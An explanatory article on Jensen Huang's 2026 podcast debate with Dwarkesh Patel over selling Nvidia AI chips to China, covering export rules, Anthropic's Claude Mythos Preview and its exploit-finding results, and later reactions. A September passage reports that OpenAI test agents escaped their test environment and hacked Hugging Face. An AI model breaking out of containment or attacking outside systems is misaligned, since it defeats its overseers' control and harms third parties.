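# Jensen Huang's Dwarkesh Podcast interview on selling AI chips to China and talking to China about AI safety

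## The interview, the model it turned on and the rules in dispute

On April 15, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia. The two men spent more than a third of the 1-hour-43-minute interview arguing about whether the United States should let Nvidia sell its artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Their test case was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced the week before and decided not to release to the public.

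Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it ever since. The company began with graphics chips for video games and now supplies much of the hardware AI companies depend on. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a chapter of Nvidia's annual report, lists revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026, up 65% on the year before. Huang has long criticised US export controls, which ban the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it. According to Fortune (2025), he argues that the controls encourage Chinese companies to develop their own alternatives and shut American companies out of the market.

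Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, historians and executives at length. His earlier guests include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who supports export controls.

### How the conversation ran

*Jensen Huang*, Patel's page with the recording and transcript, divides the interview into five chapters. The first is about whether Nvidia's real advantage is its hold on scarce components. The second, starting at 16:25, covers TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and the third, starting at 41:06, covers why Nvidia doesn't run a large cloud business. The China exchange runs for 37 and a half minutes, from 57:36 to 1:35:06. The last few minutes cover chip designs that Nvidia could pursue but doesn't.

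Patel, not Huang, brought up Mythos. He opened the China chapter by asking whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it.

Before arguing for the controls, Patel said of selling chips to China, "I actually don't know what I think", and added that he likes "to play devil's advocate against my guests". With Amodei he had taken the other side and asked why America and China could not both have very powerful AI. He argued hard for the controls over the next half hour with Huang, though he may have come to believe some of his own case.

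Patel said that Anthropic had announced Mythos "a couple days ago". Anthropic announced it on April 7, so he and Huang recorded the interview between then and April 15. At that point, outsiders had had only days to examine Anthropic's account of the model.

### The hardware in a few paragraphs

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers together repeatedly. An AI chip carries out thousands of multiplications at once, far more than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were developed from chips that drew images for games.

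People in the industry call the total supply of this computing power *compute*, whether they count it in chips or in arithmetic operations. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and they measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

Training uses chips to adjust a model's parameters, usually over weeks or months, until the model does well on its training data. Inference runs the finished model, either to answer a user or to drive an agent, a program that works through a long task largely on its own. Both need compute, and Patel's question about China concerned both. A country needs enough compute for training to build a model like Mythos, and the number of copies it can then run depends on its compute for inference. Nvidia (2026) told shareholders in the letter that opens its annual review that inference had overtaken training as the larger workload.

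The size of a training run follows from simple arithmetic:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of that speed achieved in practice

Running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand chips of half the speed would do the same work if someone could manufacture them, power them and connect them well enough to sustain 40% of their peak. Much of the disagreement between Huang and Patel is about these conditions.

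Four more terms come up constantly:

- **Process node.** Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, such as 7nm or 3nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller one means a newer process that packs in more transistors and gets more computing out of each watt. Patel described Nvidia as the largest customer for the 3nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and put Chinese production at 7nm.
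- **EUV.** Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, using light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls keep it from selling them to China.
- **HBM.** High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks right beside the AI chip and feeds it data quickly. A chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic, so slow memory can waste a fast processor, above all in inference. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make the HBM that Nvidia uses.
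- **CUDA.** This is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. It turned 20 in 2026, and a vast amount of scientific and AI software relies on it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model, Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, together with a programme for using it in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Many were critical, and they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

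Anthropic singled out three of the model's finds. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. For the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three projects had fixed the flaws by the day of the announcement.

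To use a flaw in an attack, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. Claude Mythos Preview was far better at producing exploits than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave both models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had since repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers without formal security training had also asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

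Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A laboratory that improves a model's programming should therefore expect its hacking to improve too. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000, and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. They could not know in advance which run would succeed. Whoever can afford more runs can search more software, which gives some support to Patel's worry about how many copies China could run.

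Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws because they were still unpatched. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, so that readers could later confirm that the reports had existed. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. That is a good record, but the figure of thousands of serious flaws is still an extrapolation from a much smaller sample.

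The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a step up over earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's account of the tests, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, notes that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The evidence in April 2026 therefore supported a large advance in finding and exploiting flaws, but not an ability to break into any system.

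Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical report it publishes alongside a new model, that it held the model back because the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work instead. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to restrict access. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the public heard of the model, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure that it would not damage the company's systems.

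Carlini and colleagues expect tools of this kind to favour defenders in the end, as earlier automated testing tools did. But they worry about the transition, when attackers could gain the advantage if laboratories release such models carelessly. Limited access was meant to give defenders a head start before other models caught up.

The programme for this head start is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began with eleven partners. Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco make chips and networking equipment; Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run the largest clouds; and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million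 to open-source security groups. Huang's company was therefore among the first to get the model, though neither man mentioned this in the interview.

Patel also simplified Anthropic's plan, saying the company would "hold onto it for a month" while American companies repaired their software, and then release the model. Anthropic had set no release date and did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped eventually to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The only deadline in the announcement was a promise to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

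Anthropic, the source of the argument's central example, wants tighter limits on China. In the same announcement, it called the new cyber capabilities another reason why the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Huang also has a stake in the dispute, because his company, Nvidia, wants to sell chips to China.

### The export rules up to April 15, 2026

The controls on Nvidia's chips began on August 26, 2022. The US government told Nvidia that day that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to the Nvidia filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022).

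The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, issued general rules six weeks later, on October 7. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out their scope and dates. The restrictions on advanced chips and supercomputers took effect on October 21. Those on chipmaking equipment applied at once and targeted Chinese factories that could make advanced logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below. If a Chinese company owned the factory, officials would normally refuse a licence, under a "presumption of denial". The equipment restrictions get less public attention than the ban on Nvidia's chips, but they underlie Patel's claim that China cannot make enough good chips of its own.

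The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by building versions of the A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. The A800 could exchange 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 in the A100, but did arithmetic at the same speed.

On October 17, 2023, the government closed that gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rule, effective November 16, dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on "performance density", computing performance relative to the area of the chip, to stop companies from getting round the rule with many small but efficient chips. Officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

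Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20. Regulators measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores about 2,400, compared with roughly 15,800 for the unrestricted version of the H100. But Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which made it much better for inference than you would expect from its score.

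Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that on April 9, 2025, the government told it that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. As in August 2022, it notified Nvidia directly, so the exact date rests on the company's own account. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters, April 15) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the restriction and its extension to a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia (2025) reported that May that the charge had come to $4.5 billion, for stock and orders it could no longer use.

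In August 2025 the US government loosened its policy and granted licences for some H20 sales, from which Nvidia earned only about $60 million. On December 8, President Trump announced that the United States would allow approved customers in China to buy the H200, a far stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) confirms that date. The US government was to receive a 25% fee in exchange, according to the law-firm commentary on JD Supra.

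The formal rule took effect on January 15, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now weigh each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 on total processing performance and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes both tests. Its seller must meet a list of conditions as well:

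- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

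The rules thus put supply to American customers first, which is close to Huang's position in the interview that the United States should have the most technology and have it first. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both technical limits, so the presumption of denial still applied to them. The question in Patel's chapter title, whether "we" should be selling AI chips to China, was partly out of date when he asked it, because Washington had already agreed to consider sales of one older but still powerful generation. The remaining questions were whether that was a mistake and whether to go further.

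When Nvidia filed its annual report on February 25, 2026, it had not yet earned anything from the opening and did not know whether China would let the H200s in. The U.S. government had licensed small amounts of the chips for specific Chinese customers that month. They would incur a 25% import tariff because they had to enter the United States for inspection on the way to China.

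## Huang's case for selling chips to China

Huang never laid out his argument from start to finish. He made it in pieces over half an hour, usually while rejecting one of Patel's premises. Put together from Patel's transcript, it runs like this:

1. China already has what it needs to develop AI. By Huang's count it makes at least 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, the older types that go into cars and appliances, and has half of the world's AI researchers. It has so much electricity that fully powered data centres stand empty. If Chinese chips are slower than American ones, Chinese companies can "gang up more chips".
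2. Refusing to sell therefore doesn't stop Chinese AI. Anthropic trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", and China has already passed the level of compute at which Patel's fears would begin.
3. Refusing does give away the second-largest computing market in the world. Huawei has just had a record year, and a string of other Chinese chip companies have gone public. The abandoned market gives them the scale to improve.
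4. Developers build for the hardware around them, and half of the world's AI developers are in China. A driver can change car brands overnight, but a programmer can't easily change platforms. Huang's examples were x86 and Arm, two families of processor designs that are very hard to replace.
5. China contributes more open models than any other country. If its developers tune those models to Huawei's chips, a company in India or the Middle East that wants the models has a reason to buy the chips too. The Chinese tech stack "will become superior to ours, because their models are open".
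6. The United States should therefore sell to China, keep the best chips and the most chips at home, and have its researchers agree with China's on what not to use AI for.

In the first two steps, Huang denies that the controls do much good, and in the next three he says they do harm. These claims are independent. If China turned out to be badly short of compute, he could still argue that losing its developers hurts the United States more than delaying China helps. He would then have to weigh the harm against the benefit, which he mostly avoided doing in the interview. At one point he said bluntly, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" A little later, when Patel asked him to acknowledge that selling chips could do harm, he talked instead about the harm of not selling them.

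Step 2 also assumes that extra compute beyond some threshold gives a country little of importance, at least for cyberattacks. Otherwise, Huang's claim that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else would conflict with his claim that China has plenty.

### The five-layer cake

Huang often describes AI as a "five-layer cake". Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), which appeared a month before Patel's interview, lists the layers from the bottom up as power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure means the data centres and cloud services that house the chips. Applications are what people do with AI in fields such as medicine, law and manufacturing. Huang considers this top layer the most important because he expects the country that uses AI most to benefit most.

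Huang used his cake analogy to argue that weaker chips needn't hold China back. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he told Patel. The United States is short of power, so Nvidia works hard to get more computing out of each watt. A country with nearly free electricity can run older chips and ignore the wasted power.

That is true, but a country with unlimited power still has to make or buy the chips and other equipment that go into a data centre. In the Stratechery interview, Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion. Roughly $15 billion to $17 billion of that pays for land, power and the building, and the other 70% or so buys computing, networking and storage equipment.

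Huang also used the cake comparison to make his main complaint about Washington. He accused Patel of making the chip layer lose an entire market for the sake of the model layer, and asked, "Why are you so fixated on that AI model? That one company?", evidently meaning Anthropic. He had made the same complaint more generally to Stratechery. He called it a terrible mistake to tie American companies at every layer into one package, because the package could then win only as much as its most limited layer could. He would let chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers each go after their own market.

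This is a fair description of the industry. Nvidia and Anthropic are different businesses, and a rule that protects one can cost the other billions. But models are built with chips, so the same sale can help the United States at the chip layer and hurt it at the model layer. Huang's cake analogy doesn't include a way to weigh the gain against the loss.

Huang's ranking of applications above models has some academic support. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that sided with him in a post about the interview, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding argues that countries gain power more by using a new technology across their economies than by inventing it first. His argument helps Huang against anyone who cares only about which laboratory reaches a capability first. It also helps Huang's opponents, since Chinese companies would use imported chips to spread AI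 across the Chinese economy.

### The telecommunications precedent

Huang's one historical example was the American telecommunications industry. He said policies like the ones Patel was defending had left it "policied out of basically the world", to the point where Americans no longer control their own telecommunications.

He is roughly right about the outcome. Lucent, once the equipment arm of the telephone company AT&T, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia of Finland took over the combined business a decade later. Motorola sold most of its mobile-network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. American carriers now get most of the radio equipment for their mobile networks from Nokia, Ericsson of Sweden and Samsung of South Korea. But the United States still has leading equipment makers, including Cisco in routers and Ciena in optical equipment.

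Lucent lent its customers money to buy its equipment, and many of those customers failed when the telecoms boom ended around 2001. Policy also played a part, because American regulators let carriers choose their own mobile standards. The carriers split between rival standards while Europe settled on one, which gave Ericsson and Nokia a bigger market for a single product. But a ban on selling to China did not cause the American companies' decline. Motorola and Lucent both sold a great deal of equipment there in the 1990s, and Huawei still overtook them. The episode supports Huang's warning that a country can lose a whole layer of technology and struggle to get it back, but not his proposal to prevent this by selling to China.

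### The limits he accepted

Huang said several times that the United States should have the best technology, have the most of it, and get it first. He did not ask for unlimited sales to China. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing," he told Patel. He said Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, was "for the United States". He also said that Nvidia tells American laboratories about new chips first, gives them the first chance to buy, and even invests in laboratories that can't afford them.

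Huang did not say which chips China should get, how many, or how long after American customers. He neither endorsed the limits in the January rules nor proposed others. In June he said that national security should always come first, but that officials have to be "very specific about the risk" before they write export controls (Fortune, 2026). Patel had arguably been that specific in April, when he named a particular model and kind of attack.

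### Restatements from July to December

By July the debate had moved from chips to Chinese AI models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price and was about to become free to download. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of copying capabilities from their models, and some Trump officials wanted to shut out Chinese models. Huang told the news site Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, he dismissed the fear that a downloaded model would give Beijing access to a company's systems, since the company can customise the model and run it in an isolated environment. He also argued that cheap models would bring in more users, which would increase demand for chips.

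"There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," Huang said in July, putting the possibility at zero. He sounded less confident in April, when he warned that Chinese technology could become the better choice around the world. Both statements can be true, because the April warning was about chips and assumed that Nvidia stayed shut out of China. Still, if American companies are as safe as he said in July, losing the Chinese market is less of a disaster than he told Patel it was.

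Huang also told Axios that Anthropic should offer Mythos to everyone as a service, a position he had not taken in April. He argued that "open models are available anyhow" and that developers can harden a powerful model through testing and quick repairs. Offering Mythos to everyone would end the head start for defenders, which Patel saw as the main benefit of American labs reaching that level of capability first.

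In a companion piece, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, Huang blames "science fiction" for bad policy and suggests that some companies hope for regulations that favour them. The piece also reports that the White House's top science official had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology and said it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. If that is right, Kimi K3 fits both sides of the April argument, since it is an excellent open model built on American hardware, which Huang called good news, and a Chinese laboratory used that hardware to close in on the American lead.

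Ezra Klein interviewed Huang for the *New York Times* in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Huang treated the incident as an engineering failure. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told labs not to release what they can't control, said that any lab that couldn't contain its experiments should close, and supported outside safety auditors. He rejected the labs' claim that competition means no single lab can slow down.

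These answers make whoever builds the model responsible for dangerous AI, which suits a company that sells the hardware. Huang pointed to civil and possibly criminal liability as a check on careless companies, but this works less well for China because American courts have little power over a laboratory in Beijing. He still needed the two governments to cooperate on that, and he called for it again. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of the interview, he said that unsafe AI on either side would hurt everyone.

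The same digest gives two figures that would strengthen step 5 of his argument. Huang said that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese open models, and that open models had grown from about 20% of usage at the start of the year to about 70%, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Which chips open models run best on matters more as the world relies on them more. The digest gives no source for either figure beyond Huang himself.

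By December, Huang was defending both himself and the policy. He had resigned during a scandal over his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and returned 11 days later. In his absence, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He still repeated to House members his case against a ban on all chip sales. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang reduced the case to three principles: the world's AI should run on American technology, Americans should get the newest chips first and the largest share of them, and open models are important to American innovation.

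Huang clearly retreated only on smuggling. He had once been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). He now told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). His promise that Americans will always have the best chips first depends on somebody being able to stop the smuggling.

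### The same case from someone who doesn't sell chips

ABC News reports that Huang told investors in 2025 that American companies were almost entirely shut out of a $50 billion Chinese AI market. His financial interest in reopening that market is a reason to check his facts, but it doesn't make his argument wrong, and people who don't sell chips make the same argument.

One of them is Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy who directs the Internet Governance Project. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, complains that the scandal allowed everyone to assume that the controls were wise. He attacks three premises behind them:

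- AI is a weapon, and whoever wins the race to build it will dominate everyone else. Mueller replies that most uses are civilian and that there is no finish line.
- The United States can use its hold on chips to stunt China's whole digital sector. He thinks that officials can only attempt this by extending the controls to more and more of the digital economy.
- Walls around its best products will keep the United States ahead. He credits the American lead to open markets and competition instead.

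His precedent, which is better known than Huang's, is from the 1990s, when the US government classed encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Businesses and civil-society groups fought the restrictions, the government backed down, and American companies went on to lead the market. The comparison has a serious weakness, because a government has a far better chance of controlling advanced chips than encryption. Only a handful of factories in the world can make the chips, whereas encryption is mathematics and software that anyone can copy for free.

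The Internet Governance Project's post on the Patel interview cites Federal Reserve economists who estimated that export controls since 2010 had cut the market value of the Chinese companies they targeted by $18 billion, and that of affected American companies by $158 billion. The American companies also lost 8.9% of their revenue on average. These losses are large, but the estimate leaves out any security benefit from the controls. Nvidia also hasn't run short of money for research, given how fast its revenue grew despite the H20 restrictions.

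The post also expresses doubt that a six- or nine-month lead in chips would decide a war between the two countries. That may well be right, but Patel's example was a race to repair software before attackers get the same tools, and a few months could matter a great deal in such a race.

Mueller's own evidence suggests a problem with Huang's third step, which is that lifting the controls may not bring Chinese customers back. The Chinese government has put $47 billion into the latest round of its national chip fund and is discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's products. Mueller thinks this shows that Washington is helping Beijing towards a self-sufficiency it already wants. Huang had partly conceded this problem in March, when he told Stratechery that he wasn't surprised to find the Chinese government in his way, because "China would like to have their tech stack develop". He told Patel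 that Nvidia should at least be allowed to try: "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?"

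## Patel's case that every extra chip matters

The argument that Patel set against this has fewer moving parts than Huang's, and he came back to most of them several times:

1. Compute is an input both to training a model and to running it.
2. People at Chinese labs say that compute is what holds them back. China's many excellent researchers make this more worrying, in Patel's view, because compute is what makes researchers productive.
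3. More chips would therefore give China better models sooner, and let it run more copies of them.
4. Some of those models can find and exploit flaws in software.
5. American labs reached that ability first because they had more compute. Their lead gives defenders time to repair software before an attacker has a similar model.
6. Selling chips to China shortens that time, which is a cost of the sale whatever its benefits are.

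In the last step of his argument, Patel asked Huang to grant only that selling the chips to China has a downside. He left open whether it outweighs the benefits, which he said was the thing to work out.

Patel also used one of Huang's best facts against him. If China has powered data centres standing empty, every extra chip it gets adds to its compute, and cheap electricity makes imported chips more useful there.

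### "Any compute at all"

Huang summed up Patel's argument as a claim that America would "lose everything" if it now gave China "any compute at all", and called such extremes childish. Patel replied that he had no key threshold in mind and was arguing that "any marginal compute is helpful".

Patel claimed that China could do somewhat more with somewhat more compute, whatever it has now. Huang said that China had reached the necessary threshold "and beyond". Showing that China passed a threshold long ago would refute the claim that some particular amount of compute makes the difference, but it wouldn't refute Patel's marginal claim. To do that, Huang would have had to show either that extra compute does nothing or that China would get the same amount without Nvidia.

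On the usual account of how models improve, extra compute helps. Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, illustrates this with round numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. On that curve, a lab that doubles its compute gains about 6 percentage points wherever it starts, while a lab that adds a tenth gains less than 1. More compute therefore always helps, but a given shipment helps less if a lab already has a lot. Patel was right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how much compute China is buying and how much it already has.

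Huang's misreading had some basis, since Patel had talked about "these few critical years". But that phrase was about when compute matters, not how much of it China needs.

Two of Huang's other replies were better. He asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial", and Patel wouldn't. Patel could have agreed without weakening his argument, which requires only that a sale do more harm than good. Huang also said that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and even electricity. Patel answered correctly that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory, but this doesn't establish where restrictions should end.

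Anthropic has a better answer to this. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate on December 2, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. "Controllable" is the important word because the United States can withhold chips that it designs and its allies help to make, but not China's engineers or power stations.

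### A million hackers or a thousand

Patel told Huang that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand. This part of his argument is about the compute used to run models, not to train them. If a Chinese lab had a model as good as Mythos Preview, it could use a thousand copies to search a few important programs for flaws, but with a million it could search much of the world's software at once and attack many targets before anyone had released patches. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what China could run.

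A thousand times as many copies would do less than a thousand times the damage, though, because copies that search the same program will often find the same flaws. Anthropic's thousand or so runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so a million similar runs would cost less than $20 million, a small sum for a government. A country with far less compute than the United States could still run an enormous search if it had the model and was willing to wait. That helps Huang's case, because it suggests that a serious campaign of attacks needs fairly little compute. Extra chips would mostly make the search faster, which matters when defenders are racing to repair the same flaws.

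In *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, sides with Patel here. It notes that Chinese hackers have already been found inside American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines. It also rejects Huang's threshold because armed forces, like everyone else, keep finding uses for more compute. But ChinaTalk doubts that hacking deserves so much attention, since defenders can cut important networks off from the internet and an advantage in software tends not to last. If ChinaTalk is right, step 4 is a weaker reason for controls than Patel thought. The steps about compute still hold, since armed forces also use AI for targeting and logistics.

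### What Chinese labs say about compute

For step 2, Patel referred to "quotes from the DeepSeek founder, or Qwen leadership or whatever", but he didn't quote any of them. DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose cheap, capable models startled investors in January 2025, and Qwen is the model family from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, reports similar worries among executives at leading Chinese labs, though it paraphrases them without naming them, which makes their views hard to check. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". The same executive dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic adds that the people in China who call the controls futile seem mostly to be officials and state media, who probably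 hope to influence Washington. Lab executives have their own motives too, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind.

Huang didn't dispute the quotes. When Patel raised them again, Huang said Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips "because our chips are better". Earlier he had praised Chinese researchers for inventing clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute". In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asks how China can be limited in compute and also have all it needs. Smith adds that some of China's leading AI companies have publicly blamed a shortage of compute for holding back their models.

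Huang made a serious argument that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms rather than raw hardware, so China's "army" of researchers was its real advantage. Anthropic's paper instead credits most of the gains to more compute. Patel's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because better algorithms make each chip more valuable. If a new method lets a lab do ten times as much with each chip, every additional chip is also worth ten times as much to it. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to new methods.

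Amodei makes the same point about DeepSeek. Labs have generally used their savings from better algorithms to train smarter models rather than to buy fewer chips. He also cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If the reports were right, DeepSeek's success showed that its engineers were talented, but not that a lab can manage without a lot of chips.

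### Amodei's wider case

Patel may have been playing devil's advocate, but Dario Amodei has argued for export controls in earnest for years. He also has a commercial interest in them, because his company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese labs that would buy the chips. His case is much broader than Patel's, and hacking is only a small part of it.

In the January 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to make. American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, there would be two AI powers, and China might direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while, and their lead might last because AI can help build better AI.

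Amodei's version does contain a threshold, and Huang's claim that Huawei ships "millions" of chips is a more relevant reply to him than it was to Patel. But his threshold is still far above "any compute at all". He wrote that he didn't believe the controls were ever designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, explains what he fears. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI that could watch a whole population, or control armed drones, would remove that limit. He calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, he argues, and the decisive period will probably fall within those years. (This is also where he compares the sales to arming North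 Korea, a line that Patel repeated to Huang.)

Amodei went on the podcast soon afterwards, and Patel asked him why the United States and China shouldn't both have a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for AI of this power. Amodei answered that two such countries might be less stable than two nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows what a war would do to it. If neither side knew whose AI would win, each might put its own chances at 90%, and a fight would become much more likely. He accepted that the technology would spread eventually, but he wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when countries negotiated the rules for it.

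Patel objected that this was an argument against letting AI spread anywhere. He also thought that engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s had been right in retrospect, because more than a billion people became much better off even though China stayed authoritarian. Amodei replied that America could sell China the cures that AI discovers without selling it data centres. He thought powerful AI would make economic growth easy to achieve, but political freedom would remain hard.

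In April, Huang could have used Patel's objection to argue that AI could help ordinary people in China, which is perhaps the best moral argument for selling the chips. He talked at length about what the sales would do for American industry, but never about this benefit.

Amodei hardened his position after Mythos Preview. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. He supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. Anthropic estimated in a May paper that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from "at least several months". The company asked for tighter controls again in July, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic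 calls for extending lead* (2026).

In September Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, and in the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The requests fit together because a slowdown would hurt American labs less if Chinese labs couldn't use the time to catch up. According to the headline of Stan (2026), Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script.

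The weak point in this reasoning is the step from a better model to a dominant country. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Amodei's answer depends on a forecast of how powerful AI will become. Patel assumes much less, since a model that could find thousands of serious software flaws already existed when he made his argument.

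### The only choice they have

Late in the exchange, Patel told Huang that he was contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are far better and that Chinese labs would do exactly the same things without Nvidia. Selling China better chips would give it something it lacks, but if the chips make no difference, it is hard to see why anyone there would want them.

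Huang thought the answer was obvious: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

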